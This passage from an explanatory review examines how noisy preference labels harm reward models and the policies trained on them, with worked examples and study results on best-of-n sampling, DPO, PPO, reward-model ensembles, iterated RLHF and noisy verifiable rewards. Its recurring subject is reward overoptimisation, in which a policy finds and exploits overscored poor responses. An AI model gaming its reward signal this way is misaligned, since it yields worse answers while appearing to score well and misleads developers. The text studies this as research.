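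| Cause of the label | Same person, same pair, later | Other annotators | Specialists with time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Usually chooses the other response | Mostly choose the other response | Choose the other response |
| Unstable opinion | Often changes | Divided, and change too | May see little difference |
| Shared bias | Repeats the choice | Mostly make the same choice | Choose the other response |
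| Settled taste | Repeats the choice | Divided, but each repeats their choice | May also be divided |

Such a study could be fairly small. If 100 annotators each labeled 20 repeated pairs and were 80% consistent, the margin of error for the group's consistency would be about two percentage points. The margin for each annotator would be about 18 points, too wide to judge that person fairly.

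## How noisy labels affect the model trained on the reward

Researchers usually test a reward model on a fixed set of response pairs, but a policy trained on its scores searches all the responses it could write for the ones that score highest. This search tends to find bad responses that the reward model scores too high, even when such errors are too rare to noticeably lower test accuracy.

### One overscored response among 100 good ones

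Suppose a language model can answer a prompt in 101 ways, of which 100 are equally good and one is poor. The reward model gives each good response a score of 1, but it gives the poor one 2 instead of the correct 0 because it memorised a wrong label on a similar response. Only 100 of the 5,050 possible pairs include the poor response, so the error lowers accuracy on random pairs by at most 2 percentage points. But a developer who generates all 101 responses and keeps the highest-scoring one will always get the poor one.

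Best-of-n sampling works much like this. The model samples $n$ responses, and the developer keeps the top-scoring one. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, because the best policy multiplies the odds of a response by $\exp(\text{lead}/\beta)$, where the lead is the response's advantage in score and $\beta$ is the penalty strength. The table assumes that the model initially writes the poor response 1% of the time.

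| Type of search | Chance that the final answer is the poor one |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Best of 10 | 10% |
| Best of 100 | 63% |
| Best of 500 | 99% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\beta = 1$ | 3% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\beta = 0.2$ | 60% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\beta = 0.1$ | 99.6% |

If the reward model instead scored one of the good responses far too low, the error would do almost no harm, because the policy would still have 99 others to choose from. Errors that would cancel in an average therefore do not cancel when the policy searches for the highest-scoring response. This is also why a single lucky win could put option 3 on top in the three-option example of Zhu and colleagues.

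### Flipped labels and win rates

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), an early controlled study, measured how label noise affects the policy's responses. It used models from Google's T5 family, which are small and old by current standards. The policy had 770 million parameters and the gold reward model had 11 billion. For each Reddit post or Anthropic dialogue, the policy wrote eight responses, which the researchers grouped into four pairs for the gold model to judge.

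They then made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong by flipping labels at random, drawing them from the Bradley–Terry formula with adjustable randomness, or adding a random error to each gold score before comparing the two. After training the policy with DPO, they measured its win rate, the share of prompts on which the gold model scored the new policy's response higher than the original policy's.

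When less than 30% of the labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained policy still won more than half of the comparisons at 45% noise, but fewer than half at 50%. This pattern fits the earlier calculation, in which the number of labels needed to find the majority's choice on a close pair rises steeply as the flip rate nears one half.

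The three kinds of noise did about the same harm at the same rate. Two of them put most of the errors on close pairs, so the result is evidence against the idea that errors on close pairs matter less. Gao and colleagues conclude that the rate of noise matters but the type does not. However, all three types were random, so none of them consistently pushed the policy toward worse responses, as a shared preference among labelers for longer responses would.

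Stronger penalties and higher dropout did not help, and sometimes made the policy worse. Keeping only the pairs with clearly different gold scores helped when the errors fell mostly on close pairs, even though the most reliable setting discarded more than half the data. This filtering made no difference when every pair was equally likely to be flipped. It used the gold reward model's scores, which developers don't have in practice, so these gains are a best case.

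### A guarantee for ranking accuracy

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, explain in theory why moderate noise may do little damage. Their result covers DPO and several related losses. They represent each prompt by the $d$-dimensional vector the language model computes for it, and assume these vectors form two clusters on a sphere. The right answer is a single token, which differs between the clusters. Each label flips independently with probability $\varepsilon$, and training stops after a limited number of steps, before the loss has fallen far.

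The guarantee applies, with high probability, to flip rates up to

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - C\,\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, $\gamma$ measures how tight the clusters are, and $C$ is a constant. Below this limit, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly is at most

$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)$$

for another constant $c$. The flip rate does not appear in the second formula, so the guarantee is equally strong at 5% noise and at 30%, provided both are below the limit. If $C$ and $\gamma$ were both 1, the limit would be about 1% with 200 examples, 32% with 2,000 and 43% with 20,000.

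Looser clusters require more examples. The number required grows at least as fast as $1/\bigl(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2\bigr)$, which includes the same factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ as vote counting. In experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers trained on statements that do and do not express a given trait. Accuracy held up under more noise for "willingness to make acausal trades" than for "desire to remove safety precautions". The model represented the two kinds of statement very differently for the first trait and more alike for the second.

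The theorem offers less assurance when the errors are concentrated in one cluster of examples. Im and Li remark that if each example has its own flip rate, the result should hold with the average rate. But suppose 80% of the labels in one cluster are wrong and none in the other, for an average of 40%. If the two clusters lie at right angles, the model learns the wrong answer for the whole first cluster in the first training steps.

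The guarantee also applies only to ranking new pairs drawn from the same source as the training data, so it does not cover the quality of the policy's responses, or responses that become common only after training begins to optimize the policy for high scores.

### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) studied that search directly in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, then mislabelled 25% of the pairs to imitate disagreement between annotators. They trained reward models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters on this data for five epochs. They then either picked the best of up to 12,500 responses from a policy with 1.4 billion parameters or trained the policy for 3,000 steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement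 learning algorithm.

Label noise made overoptimisation easier to produce. With clean labels, the team found it hard to observe in best-of-n sampling, even with 12,500 responses to choose from. When 25% of the labels were wrong, gold reward rose at first and then fell as $n$ increased.

Their remedy was to train five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combine the scores in one of three ways. The first takes the mean and the second takes the lowest score. The third subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

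$$R = \text{mean} - \lambda \times \text{variance}$$

If the five models score a poor response 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, the mean is 2, the lowest score is 1, and the penalised score with $\lambda = 0.5$ is 0. A better response that all five models score 1.5 gets 1.5 under every rule. Only the mean ranks the poor response above the better one.

With noisy labels, best-of-n sampling still led to overoptimisation under the mean, but not under the two cautious rules. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 75% with noisy labels and about 30% with clean labels. For the 44-million-parameter models, the table shows how often the final policy beat policies trained on single reward models.

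| Rule | Best-of-n, clean labels | Best-of-n, 25% wrong | PPO, clean labels | PPO, 25% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 54.9% | 57.8% | 58.1% | 60.2% |
| Lowest score | 57.1% | 58.3% | 59.4% | 62.2% |
| Penalty for disagreement | 57.2% | 58.2% | 60.2% | 63.0% |

These win rates are small compared with the gain in average reward, perhaps because single reward models fail badly on some prompts and do well on others. With PPO, the cautious rules needed only a small penalty for moving away from the original policy ($\beta = 0.01$) to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered the policy's final quality.

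One test prompt asked for the airport closest to Seattle. The PPO policy trained on a single reward model named the right airport, then repeated several times that it was a major hub and a popular destination. The policies trained with the cautious ensemble rules avoided this repetition, which is a symptom of overoptimisation, but their answers were inaccurate. One placed the airport 43 miles away and the other placed it 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south of downtown.

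All five reward models trained on the same wrong labels, so any protection has to come from differences in how they generalise to new responses. Random errors seem to produce such differences, since the models disagreed much more from the start when 25% of the labels were wrong. If annotators consistently favoured longer answers, all five models would probably learn to do the same, and their agreement would make the wrong scores look reliable.

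### Retraining on what the policy writes

Developers can also collect new labels once the policy has changed. If the policy starts to produce the poor response from the first example, annotators can vote it down. If they compare it with good responses ten times and 20% of their labels are flipped, there is a 97% chance that most of the ten votes will go against it and outweigh the original mistake.

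Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of this procedure in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions, a gold reward model labelled the new pairs, and they trained a new reward model and a new policy. After one round, heavy optimisation pushed the gold reward below zero. After four rounds, the gold reward stayed positive under the same amount of optimisation, though gains levelled off after the third round and some overoptimisation remained.

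Training each reward model on the data from all rounds worked best. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was the safest choice, because policies that continued from the previous round often never recovered from overoptimisation, even with a better reward model.

The study shows that retraining helps a reward model score unfamiliar responses. It does not show how well retraining corrects annotators' mistakes, because the study added no errors to the gold model's labels. New votes should average out random mistakes, but not a bias that annotators share.

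### Noisy rewards in reasoning training

Noisy rewards did little harm in one study of mathematical training. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter language model Qwen-2.5-7B on problems with checkable answers and reversed 40% of the rewards. Its accuracy still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% when every reward was correct. When they instead rewarded typical reasoning phrases such as "First, I need to", without checking the answer, accuracy still peaked above 70%. This suggests that the model could already do much of the mathematics and that training mainly brought out this ability. Noise may do more harm when the reward is a policy's only source of information about what people prefer.

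Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the wider claim that such training is robust to noise. They most directly challenge a 2025 paper on spurious rewards by Shao and colleagues, which reported large gains from training on answers that were supposedly all wrong. Zhu and Kang checked those answers and found that at least 16% were right. When they removed these and retrained, accuracy was 8.5 to 10 points lower than with correct answers, and no better than when the model earned a reward merely for putting its answer in a box.

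They also tested the effect of real human errors. In a random sample of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, 372 had mistakes. Correcting them raised the accuracy of models trained on the sample by 5.7 to 12.1 points.

Zhu and Kang object that Lv and colleagues flipped rewards at random, whereas real errors are tied to particular questions. They did not repeat Lv's experiment, so their results are not a failed replication of it. With half of the answers wrong, Zhu and Kang's models scored a little over 3 points below clean training on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. That is close to the 3 points that Lv and colleagues lost with 40% of rewards reversed. The larger losses came from data with no correct answers and from the human errors in BIRD.

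### Errors redrawn each time and errors fixed in advance

The distinction between random flips and wrong answer keys matters for reward models too. Suppose a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, but reverses each verdict independently with probability 0.4. A right answer then earns 0.6 on average and a wrong one 0.4. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.2, but right answers still earn more on average on every question, and the policy can detect the difference by trying each question many times.

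If 40% of the answer keys are wrong instead, the overall error rate is the same, but on those questions the policy earns 1 every time it gives the listed wrong answer and 0 every time it gives the right one. Further attempts only strengthen the mistake. *Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues, covers the general case. For two competing answers, noise only slows learning if the right answer still earns more reward on average, and it reverses learning if the wrong answer earns more.

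A reward model's errors are like those in a wrong answer key, because it gives the same response the same score every time. Once training has turned a random misclick into a scoring error, the error stays fixed while the policy trains. In the example with 101 responses, the poor one gets 2 undeserved points whenever it appears. If the reward model instead added 2 points to a random 2% of all scores, redrawn each time, every response would gain 0.04 points on average, and reinforcement learning would still favour the good ones. Best-of-n sampling would sometimes pick a response because it had received the extra points, but that response would seldom be the poor one.

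Corrections that assume fresh, independent errors may fail for the same reason. *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives two corrections for graders that randomly accept wrong answers and reject right ones at known rates. Zhu and Kang tested one of them on wrong answer keys and found no consistent improvement, even though they gave it the true error rate.

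A fixed error also affects training only if the policy can produce the wrongly scored response. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out that a wrong answer key matters only if the policy sometimes produces the listed answer. The wrong answers in Zhu and Kang's main experiment came from an earlier run of the same model, so it reproduced them easily and received an average reward 149% higher than with correct keys. An overscored response is likewise harmless until the policy begins to write it. A stronger policy, or a longer search, can find overscored responses that a weaker policy never produced.

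### When reward model accuracy predicts policy quality

A much more accurate reward model can lead to a worse policy. The following table compares two reward models by the average quality of the response each scores highest, in standard deviations above a typical response. The first model has an accuracy of 75%, because it makes errors on every response that are as large as the real differences in quality. The second has an accuracy of 98%. It scores nearly every response perfectly, but it gives its highest scores to the 1% of responses that are poor (2 standard deviations below average).

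| Responses to choose from | Perfect scores | 75% accurate, errors everywhere | 98% accurate, errors on 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | −0.35 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | −2.00 |

The more accurate model is the better choice with ten responses, but with a hundred it is worse than picking a response at random. Accuracy is therefore a fair guide when the search is mild and the errors are spread out, but a poor one when a few large errors are among the highest scores. Such errors can arise when the model memorises labels or when the training data has few examples of some kinds of response.

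Evidence from trained models is mixed. Coste and colleagues compared five reward models that differed only in their random seed and had similar validation losses. Overoptimisation occurred with some of the lower-loss models but not with the one that had the highest loss. The labels in that comparison were clean, and five models are too few to establish a pattern.

Few recent studies of noisy labels report both prediction accuracy and policy quality, and their results conflict. With CleanRM, predictions were more accurate and the policy's answers were safer. The method in *When Human Preferences Flip* was more accurate than DPO but did not improve on its win rate. Lin and colleagues found that removing near-ties hardly changed their reward models' accuracy but clearly improved the policies. None of these studies varied accuracy while holding everything else constant, so they don't show how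 strongly accuracy and policy quality are linked. PrefCleanBench judged cleaning methods by the policies' answers, so its comparisons don't depend on that link.

The reward model's accuracy should predict more when the test set includes responses the policy writes late in training. Wolf and colleagues found that reward models' scores drifted from gold scores as the policy moved further from its starting point, and a test set of early responses would not reveal that drift. The test labels also need to be free of the annotators' shared habits.

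A cheap check is to have people judge the responses that the reward model scores highest. For each of 50 prompts, the policy writes 100 responses, and a careful annotator compares the top-scoring one with another picked at random. With the 98% accurate model in the table, about 32 of the 50 top-scoring responses would be poor. An ordinary test on 50 random pairs would include only about one such response.
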